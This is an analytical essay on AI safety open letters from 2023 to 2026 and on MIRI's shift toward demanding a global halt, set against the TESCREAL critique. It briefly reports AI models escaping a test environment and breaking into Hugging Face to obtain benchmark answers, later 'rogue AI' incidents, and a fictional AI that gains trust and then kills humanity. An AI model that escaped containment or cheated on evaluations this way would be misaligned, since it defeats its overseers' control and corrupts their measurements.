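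The institute believed that the companies' leaders would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop on their own, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. The pause was supposed to bind every important developer, so a chief executive who wanted to stop if everyone else did could have signed. None of the leading ones did. This is limited evidence against the institute's view, because an executive who wanted a pause might have doubted that rivals would comply, and would have looked foolish if the company carried on after signing.

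The executives who did sign had less to lose. They included Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute; Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, a company best known for an image generator; and Connor Leahy of the small lab Conjecture. The institute said its call concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, so the pause would have stopped other people's work. That doesn't show that any of the three signed for that reason, and the institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

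The list of signatories was unreliable for a while. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people added false names before the institute tightened its checks. The institute also acknowledged that some real signatories had hedged, and said this was fine because full agreement wasn't possible.

### The reply from Gebru, Bender and colleagues

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter on 31 March 2023 (DAIR, 2023). All four had worked on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models and the letter's first reference. Bender wrote on Twitter that they had criticised the headlong rush to bigger models in 2020, and that the dangers they had in mind were concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment,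 never AI that was too powerful.

In their reply, the critics accepted several of the institute's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They traced the talk of powerful digital minds to longtermism, which they called dangerous because it ignores the harm that existing systems do. They listed three such harms: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power in the hands of a few people. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding builders responsible for what their products do. They also wanted immigrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers to have a say, instead of leaving the matter to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money.

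Gebru and her colleagues also opposed the race, in one respect more strongly than the institute. The institute asked companies to step back from a "dangerous race" for a time. Gebru and her colleagues objected to the assumption that there was one path and "our only choice is how fast to run" along it. They saw the race as a series of business decisions made for profit, which regulation could change. Their reply does not call for a pause, and a company could in principle follow the reply's proposed rules on disclosure and liability and still train larger models.

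The charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and it called for liability rules and for taking decisions away from "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that the reply quotes with approval. The charge is fair about workers and about data taken without consent, which the letter never mentions. The institute argued in its defence that present and future harms are both worth working on, and it named laws it had supported on present harms, including the EU's AI Act.

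Gebru and her colleagues weren't surprised that a longtermist organisation had written such a letter, since they believed the institute wanted enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. But they were "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed. That makes sense only if they saw most of those signatories as outsiders to the ideology whom the institute had drawn in. This is a narrower charge than the later one in the TESCREAL dispute, that doomers and accelerationists belong to one movement.

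The letter's text also fits poorly with the posthuman charge. One of its rhetorical questions is whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the expected answer is clearly no. A footnote lists human cloning, changes to inheritable genes and eugenics among the technologies that society has rightly paused. Gebru and her colleagues objected that the footnote described eugenics, a real and harmful practice, as only "potentially" catastrophic. Their objection is reasonable, but transhumanists who wanted to redesign the species would be unlikely to cite changes to inheritable genes as something rightly paused. A defender of the charge could answer that the institute wrote for a wide public and left out its deeper hopes.

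Other critics focused on the letter's effects. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected it to benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate, because it fed the hype about their products and made present harms harder to deal with. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter presented questionable ideas as given and so promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Both criticisms are versions of the common-effect claim, and neither critic had evidence yet, since the letter was a few days old.

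### One sentence about extinction

In a statement of only 22 words, the Center for AI Safety declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Fortune that a longer text can lose its main message and that people might object to small details. The centre said it wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared the worry.

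The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk got signatures from lab leaders who hadn't signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Legg of DeepMind and Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta was the exception among the large companies. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, hadn't signed, and neither had Musk. The center confirmed names by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the institute's letter.

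Meyer explained the change of heart by saying that the statement made the technology sound powerful and contained nothing "that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Bender said people should worry about what companies were doing now in the name of AI, and forget about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

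Meyer's explanation fits the timing, because the same executives who did not sign a demand in March signed a warning in May. But signing such a warning also carries risks for a chief executive. It invites regulators' attention and gives opponents a quotation they can use for years. Russell used the developers' warnings this way in 2025, when he defended the superintelligence statement as a request for safety measures on a technology that "according to its developers" might well cause human extinction. The executives' signatures helped make that argument possible.

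The extinction statement provides almost no evidence about its signatories' goals, since all three lab heads signed it and kept building frontier AI. In the worked example, opposition that takes this little effort should have a likelihood ratio near 1 to 1, so the assumed 0.4 against 0.7 probably favored the signatories too much.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement calls for a ban with no fixed end date, to be lifted only once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. The total had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

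The institute's website now carries its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), under a later date. The announcement lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and a papal adviser on AI. It names no head of a leading lab.

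The same announcement includes a poll of Americans. Only 5 per cent supported unregulated development as it then stood, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark claimed from the first figure that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95 per cent includes people with no opinion and people who might accept a race under rules. The 64 per cent figure is the relevant one, and it shows that a majority favoured waiting.

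Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One wrote in Asia Times that the statement was an "unequivocal call for a global ban", in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The text supports both readings, because the difference depends on how hard the conditions are to meet and who decides that scientists have reached a broad consensus. LeCun and Hinton disagree so much that reaching one could take decades.

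Their stated reasons for signing the same sentence differ even more. Bengio spoke of what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treated it as a possible goal. The actor Stephen Fry thought there was no need to pursue it, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral. The test for a shared ideology is whether a person would accept a permanent ban. By that test, Moore and probably Harari don't share it, and Bengio's remark leaves his position open.

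This statement is stronger evidence against the common-goal claim than the pause letter, because its conditions may take decades to satisfy. However, it concerns superintelligence rather than AGI, so a person who wanted human-level AGI by 2028 and nothing beyond it could have signed sincerely. That position would be hard to hold for anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to follow soon after AGI.

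### Employees ask for a way to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier" came from inside the industry. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a security benchmark. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build those tools.

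In July 2026, the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy in Washington, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Headlines often left out this distinction. ABC11 ran a CNN report under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which would lead readers to think the signatories were demanding one.

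A first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the few others from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines. Nearly a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously. The signatories include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer as well as researchers. Some work on making models more capable, such as staff who run the initial training of OpenAI's models.

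*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi, gives an outsider's estimate that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The estimate divides the number of names on the list by staff numbers from LinkedIn. Some of Google's signatories work outside DeepMind, so the last figure is probably too high. The proportion was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Amodei, had signed. Employees there were publicly agreeing with him, which can't have taken much courage. Some people signed anonymously, perhaps because they expected trouble at work, which would suggest that signing did take courage, but they may instead have wanted to hide their names from strangers on the internet.

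Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In its endorsement, OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", which resembles its earlier statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree on limits to the growth of computing power. The Future of Life Institute quoted that statement in 2023 and replied, "That point is now." Three years later OpenAI still put that point in the future, but by then it was willing to help prepare for it.

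The signatories' comments show that people with very different views signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan for one. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, looked forward to a galaxy made possible by "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and promised accelerationist readers to fight any permanent pause.

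McCoy's comment is close to the picture of the future that Torres attributes to the whole TESCREAL movement, including the stars, the superintelligences and the end of death. It shows that at least one person who wants a means of slowing AI down holds that picture. Carroll's comment is hard to fit into it, because an indefinite ban might mean that the superintelligences never arrive. Their signatures alone would not reveal this difference in ideology.

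Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the vagueness that made such a list of signatories possible, calling the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. In his view, the public would take the phrase about addressing "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while the signatories privately meant machines that might displace humanity. He also disliked that the letter opened with the promise of a better future. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, nobody would begin the announcement by talking about better commutes. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get the signatures, since each stronger word would have lost some signatories.

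By September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing that month. In November, OpenAI proposed a way to measure progress, based on how well its models predict text, that might help the companies pace development (Zvi, *AI #196*).

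### Letters since October 2026

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced models, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). They wanted companies to physically isolate models from outside networks during tests, accept independent supervision of those tests, and report serious security incidents to a registry that would eventually become public. A University of Toronto professor said the summer's escapes had prompted the letter.

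It also responded to the White House accord, under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had made voluntary safety commitments a few weeks before. The scientists thought voluntary measures weren't enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the EU's AI Act already gave sufficient protection. LeCun, who again didn't sign, blamed the escapes on engineering failures and saw no existential threat in them. The demand is narrower than a pause, since a company could meet all of it and keep training at full speed. But unlike "Pacing the Frontier", it would apply at once.

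In November, a loose coalition against Anthropic produced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the other notable petition of the autumn. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that when Meta's chief announced that superintelligence was arriving, a congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn the public before Congress regulated the industry.

### Lab leaders and demands to stop

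According to the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, AI company leaders other than Musk didn't sign the pause letter but did sign the extinction statement, which asked for no restrictions. The guide is slightly wrong about the exception, because Mostaque and Leahy also signed the pause letter while running AI companies, and Musk hadn't yet announced xAI. None of the heads of the leading labs signed the pause letter, and none are among the announced names on the superintelligence statement.

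In 2026 the pattern partly changed. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a text about slowing down. Zvi's list of prominent signatories doesn't include Altman or Hassabis, and he noticed that xAI was missing altogether. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman had said on a podcast that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. Several lab leaders now accept in public that someone may have to slow the race, but none of them has signed a demand to stop, because "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't contain one.

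Four letters and a handful of executives are too few to show why lab leaders signed some letters and not others. The pause letter differed from the extinction statement in its demand, but also in its organiser, length and list of present-day harms. Still, the heads of the leading companies signed none of the letters that would have required their companies to act immediately, as one would expect if they were protecting their own work.

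The petitions do not clearly separate safety researchers from lab leaders. The best-known safety researchers who signed the demands for a halt, such as Bengio, Hinton and Russell, work outside the companies. In 2026, many prominent safety researchers inside the companies, including Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind and Jan Leike at Anthropic, signed the same text as their companies' senior executives. Hinton's history suggests that the workplace matters. He held back from criticising any company while Google employed him, and he signed the extinction statement within weeks of leaving. Judging by the petitions, a person's employer predicts which letters they will sign at least as well as being a safety researcher does.

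### What a signature can show

A signature records a public position on one text at one time. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" have some value because more than a thousand people inside the industry publicly said that the world can't currently slow the race on purpose, so their employers can't easily claim that only outsiders think so.

A missing signature is harder to interpret, because people had different reasons for not signing. Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, and Ng did not sign because he thought it asked for far too much. Hinton, who also did not sign, was still at Google at the time.

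The signatories' motives can't be established either. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed in 2026, complained that critics always suspect such petitions are meant to hype products or capture regulators. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signatory he knew was sincere. He guessed that critics prefer the cynical explanation because the sincere one is frightening. His testimony is decent evidence about his acquaintances but little evidence about the executives at the top of the list. Sincerity and self-interest can also coincide. In the same week, Anthropic did not sign an open letter in favour of models that anyone can download, according to Willison (2026), and it later argued for a crackdown on rivals who copy American models on a large scale. A company could take these positions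 because it believes its own warnings, because it wants less competition, or both.

Outsiders can judge a little more easily what signatories gave up. Those who signed the superintelligence statement and had no stake in the industry gave up nothing, and the employees who signed in 2026 mostly agreed with their bosses. Geoff Penington of OpenAI came closest to admitting a conflict. He wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder. He was confessing discomfort, but the comment didn't require him to stop looking for those improvements.

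People who signed the same statements have since acted differently. Dragan and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed the extinction statement in 2023 as professors at Berkeley, and by 2026 they were vice-presidents at Google and Meta. Jacob Coxon was one of 533 people at Anthropic who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. About six weeks later he had quit, warning that the industry hadn't grasped the "civilizational stakes" of its rush, according to Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. Anthropic had endorsed the same letter, but by the day its shares began trading in November it had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released two new GPT-6.2 models, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

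## Calls to stop outright: Yudkowsky's TIME article and MIRI's change of purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the pause letter understated the danger and asked for too little, so he did not sign it. He explained why in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, just after the letter appeared. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month halt was better than none, but he wanted governments to stop the training of large AI models everywhere, with no end date. His institute, MIRI, had spent two decades on the technical problem of making superintelligence safe, and it then reorganised around the same demand.

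### The argument in TIME

Yudkowsky's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people. Nobody can calculate in advance when that will happen, and a company could pass the point without noticing.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. Engineers can train a model without understanding what goes on inside it.
3. A superhuman AI that didn't care about people would kill them all, though not out of hatred, because it would have other uses for the matter they are made of.
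4. People would lose the fight. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a leading chess program, or the eleventh century at war with the twenty-first. The AI could start without a body, since some laboratories will make proteins from DNA sequences that a customer sends by email.
5. There would be no second attempt. In other fields people learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.
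6. The safety research would take decades. AI took more than sixty years to get from the first idea to the models of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long.

Someone who accepts all six steps has little reason to settle for a six-month pause. In the discussion on LessWrong, readers who already worried about AI mostly objected to how Yudkowsky had presented steps two and three. One complained that he kept asserting near-certain extinction without giving newcomers an argument for it. He had left out the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a very clever system need not be kind. Another reader thought no existing argument was rigorous enough to support a flat statement that everyone will die.

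How much the certainty matters depends on the doubter's own estimate of the risk. A reader who put it at 1 per cent found the proposals deranged. Others thought it strange that anyone would favour different policies at 10 and 90 per cent, since a 10 per cent chance of extinction is already far worse than most things governments treat as emergencies.

Yudkowsky wanted the halt to cover governments and armies as well as companies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as better methods got more out of the same chips. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage. The only exception he considered was AI trained purely on problems in biology, and he would have dropped even that if it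 complicated matters.

### The rogue data centre

The article's passage on enforcing the moratorium got the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

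Readers on LessWrong argued at length about whether Yudkowsky's proposal was a call for violence. His defenders compared it to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which have clear terms and, in their view, make war less likely. His critics pointed out that the bombs would fall on a country that had never signed a treaty. They also said that states rarely attack anyone over arms treaties, and that the legality of such attacks is doubtful. The few precedents include Israel's bombing of an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007. Neither raid led to a war, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

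Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that politics rests on force. He said that people who defy a law go to jail, and that a treaty that works may require sanctions that starve families. He cited George Orwell's complaint that euphemism wins support for brutal policies by hiding the harm they do. Yudkowsky is open about that harm, but he doesn't say what should happen when the country that refuses has nuclear weapons. If the United States and China both joined, most of the remaining refusers would be weaker states, and the Israeli raids would be a fair comparison. If either stayed out, he would be asking governments to take a risk that they don't currently take over any arms treaty.

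Someone who cares only about people now alive might also accept a terrible war to prevent superintelligence if they were nearly sure it would kill everyone, so the passage doesn't prove that Yudkowsky is a longtermist. His earlier remark about leaving enough survivors to reach the stars is better evidence that he also has the distant future in mind.

An exchange between two readers of the article comes closer to what Torres means by a family dispute. One put the risk at about 1 per cent, a view they described as mainstream among accelerationists, and said a long delay could lead to between a hundred million and a billion deaths by holding up medicine that extends life. The other, who was 53, replied that at 1 per cent the right answer would be full speed ahead, but that at the real odds "I'm one of the corpses I'm prepared to throw on the pile". When the first asked for vastly more spending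 on life extension as compensation, the second answered "Hell yes". They wanted the same future but disagreed about AI because one thought the risk was many times higher.

The article reached people whom earlier warnings hadn't. According to MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, written by Harlan Stewart, it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing, where a Fox News reporter asked whether the claim that everyone on Earth would die was as crazy as it sounded. The reception within the industry seems to have been worse. One LessWrong reader reported that the prevailing view inside a leading lab was that Yudkowsky had come across as "an unhinged lunatic". That is one person's account of one workplace, but if it is right, the article hurt his reputation among the people he had spent years trying to persuade.

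### From building a superintelligence to stopping one

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with the opposite aim, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. His co-founders were Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In 1998 he had written "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", a line the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou quotes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. In the early 2000s he expected his team to build a superintelligence by about 2008 or 2010, according to Torres in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. MIRI at its founding therefore fitted even the strict version of the common-goal claim.

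Yudkowsky gave up the assumption when he looked into how to make such a system friendly, and by around 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. Between about 2006 and 2012 it mostly built communities, including the rationalists, that cared about existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it moved to "agent foundations", mathematical work on how an idealised reasoner would make decisions and keep its goals, and in 2017 it added research closer to engineering. It still hoped to help someone build a safe superintelligence. MIRI (2017) told its donors that its mission was to ensure smarter-than-human AI had a positive impact, and they gave more than its highest target.

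In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". The institute cut back its research and spent the next two years looking for a plan it could believe in. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy called "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, and it is unclear whether Yudkowsky was joking.

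In 2023 MIRI's leaders lost more of their hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected. They also became slightly more hopeful about governments, because the public had taken the TIME article better than they had feared and Hinton and Bengio had begun to speak out. That December, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of the sixteen people invited. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI to the senators as a research organisation that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

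In January 2024 he announced that policy and public communication would probably come before research. MIRI now had three objectives:

- In policy, it would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users.
- In communications, it would explain the danger to a wide audience and make the subject normal to talk about.
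- In research, it would keep some alignment work going and add studies that support the other two objectives.

Bourgon thought the policy effort was very unlikely to save anyone, but he backed it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

MIRI's leadership and staff changed too. Bourgon had moved up from chief operating officer, and Soares became president. Lisa Thiergart took charge of research and Gretta Duleba of communications. By April 2024 MIRI had also set up a technical governance team, which studies how a government could monitor or limit AI development in practice. It had two members, and Stewart wrote that it should have five to eight by the end of the year.

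Duleba's communications strategy, published in May under the heading "Shut it Down", set the objective of convincing the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide before it was too late. She argued for bluntness because politicians trade concessions, which weakens strong laws before they pass. She thought they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they came to believe that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. She also wrote that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She didn't name any of them, so outsiders can't check this claim.

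In the meantime, MIRI also asked governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and working procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 asked for something similar, but MIRI had proposed the off-switch only as second best to a halt.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Main work |
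|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Alignment research, with the largest team in its history |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Reduced research and a search for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | The book, the draft treaty and meetings with policymakers |
| 2026 | $8 million (middle of its projections) | More outreach and governance research |

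At the end of 2024, MIRI had $16 million in reserve but didn't know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund its new campaign. A year later it held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. MIRI reported in 2026 that it had raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some larger gifts came later.

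MIRI's change of purpose is moderate evidence that its opposition is sincere, because an organisation that secretly wanted AGI soon would have found it easier to continue the research that donors had liked. But MIRI had already decided that the research was failing, so it gave up less than it would have in 2017.

### The book and the treaty

The main product of the new strategy was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Its central claim is that if any group on Earth builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. MIRI (2025) quoted this claim in its appeal to donors and added that the authors weren't exaggerating. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares above 95.

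As Konstantinou reconstructs Yudkowsky and Soares's case, a system's abilities and its values are independent, and training shapes how an AI behaves during training without fixing what it will want once it has more options. They compare this to evolution, which gave people appetites that led them to eat well and have children, but people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares add that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather power and to stop others from interfering, an idea known as instrumental convergence. They illustrate it with a story about an AI called Sable, which gains people's trust and eventually wipes them out. They don't claim to know how events would actually unfold, only that nearly all paths end this way.

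Konstantinou objects that the huge range of conceivable goals doesn't show which goals a trained system is likely to have, and that human history explains sweeteners and contraception fairly easily. He also argues that seeking some power isn't the same as seeking all of it. Wanting to cross the street doesn't make him want to conquer the city, even if conquering it would make crossing slightly easier. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that conquering a city would be difficult and dangerous for him, but might be neither for a superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book easier to read than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work but "significantly less coherent".

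MIRI's governance team had worked on the policy before the book appeared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways states might respond to advanced AI. In one they leave the companies mostly alone, as they do now, and in another they hold each other back with threats of sabotage. The team concluded that only the scenario it called "Off Switch and Halt" avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It then published an annotated draft treaty alongside the book and a draft international agreement soon afterwards. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presents the draft as showing that a global halt is possible. Even if the draft's rules are workable, that doesn't show that China or the United States would accept them.

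Enforcement is again the weakest part. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objected that the plan relies on the superpowers trusting each other and could easily start a nuclear war that would kill humanity before AI could. Konstantinou argues that inspectors can find enriched uranium and giant data centres, but might not be able to find a dangerous AI system. AI methods keep getting more efficient, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so such a system might one day run on hardware too small to detect. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in TIME by proposing a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time. But a lower ceiling means monitoring more computers, and people who are 99 per cent sure of doom might accept a great deal of surveillance.

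In 2026 MIRI published a call in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, for the US government to lead a global halt. It also started a daily news service called AI StopWatch. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier AI, MIRI told its supporters that this was an excellent time to ask their representatives for an international halt. In October it updated a memo that collects statements by Chinese officials in favour of international cooperation on AI. The memo addresses the usual objection that China would never join, but such statements commit a government to very little.

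By early November MIRI was writing that the global conversation about AI had begun. It pointed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, talk among chief executives and employees of a slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

### What Torres says the book leaves out

Torres reviewed the book for Truthdig and called it propaganda for the TESCREAL ideologies. Torres argues that readers will take the title to mean that nobody should ever build a superintelligence, while the authors mean only that nobody should build one yet. The best evidence for this is a footnote to MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, which says that failing to build smarter-than-human systems "someday would be tragic" and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. The January update had already said it would be an enormous tragedy if superintelligence never came.

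Torres also criticizes how Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "extinction". Philosophers distinguish terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction, because they would count posthuman descendants as humanity.

Torres supports this with quotations from Yudkowsky. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the replacement wouldn't be better. In a conversation with Daniel Faggella, whom Torres calls an outright extinctionist, he said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." Elsewhere he wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children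 once transhuman ones were possible, and compared it to deliberately having a disabled child. He also talked about beings of light living in a computing fabric powered by the sun, with the Earth perhaps emptied of people and kept as a park. Torres concludes that our species would disappear whether or not the superintelligence was under control.

These quotations are strong evidence for the common-premises claim, at least for Yudkowsky, because nobody who valued the human species for its own sake would make that trade, even as a thought experiment. Some of the quotations are less sinister in context. Yudkowsky told Faggella that humanity doesn't face this choice, and while musing about children he defended the right of living people to take eternal youth and refuse the brain upgrades, so the empty Earth needn't involve killing anyone. Torres quotes much less from Soares, mainly what he wrote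 jointly with Yudkowsky. None of the quotations show what the rest of MIRI's staff believe.

The accusation of dishonesty is partly fair. MIRI published its footnote openly, and the book's central sentence is about present techniques, so a careful reader can see that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't ruling out superintelligence forever. Someone who reads only the title won't see this, and a footnote is an odd place for it when MIRI prides itself on telling the whole truth bluntly. Konstantinou, who is more sympathetic to the book, also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares play down their transhumanism to build a broad coalition.

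Torres is wrong, though, that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", unless that phrase allows for a wait of decades or generations. Yudkowsky thought the safety work could take thirty years or more. He and Soares also think people shouldn't attempt alignment until they have enhanced their own minds, for instance by copying brains into computers, and that the smarter people who result should take on the problem. That could take generations. MIRI's researchers do expect the technology soon. Most of them took part in a poll in late 2023, and the median answer was nine years. MIRI has since written that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Because they expect it soon, they want governments to act quickly to prevent it.

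The demand for a halt contradicts the common-goal claim in its strict form, but MIRI's long-term hopes support the common-premises claim. So does the proposal to wait for enhanced humans before ending the halt, which is itself a transhumanist plan. Unlike Torres, MIRI would not accept a permanent ban. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though not that one is close. Torres also thinks control is impossible even in principle, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with a perpetual motion machine. That comparison is too strong, because well-tested laws of physics forbid perpetual motion and nobody has found a similar law against controlling AI. Torres and Yudkowsky would still want governments to do much the same thing this year.

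People who share the hope and want to build now don't regard Yudkowsky as an ally. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) is a hostile review from that side, and its title fairly summarizes the disagreement.

MIRI's history also fits the common-origin claim, since its founder, Yudkowsky, set out to build the superintelligence he now wants to ban and had early ties to DeepMind's founders and their first big investor. The common-effect claim is harder to settle. Sam Altman once joked on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, and Transformer's *Book Review* describes his warnings about the power of AI as "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, thinks the book accidentally hypes the companies' products, and the science writer Adam Becker called its authors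 useful idiots. The stronger evidence concerns the years when MIRI still wanted someone to build a safe superintelligence. A campaign to make building one illegal might affect readers differently, and none of these critics offers figures on the effect in either period.

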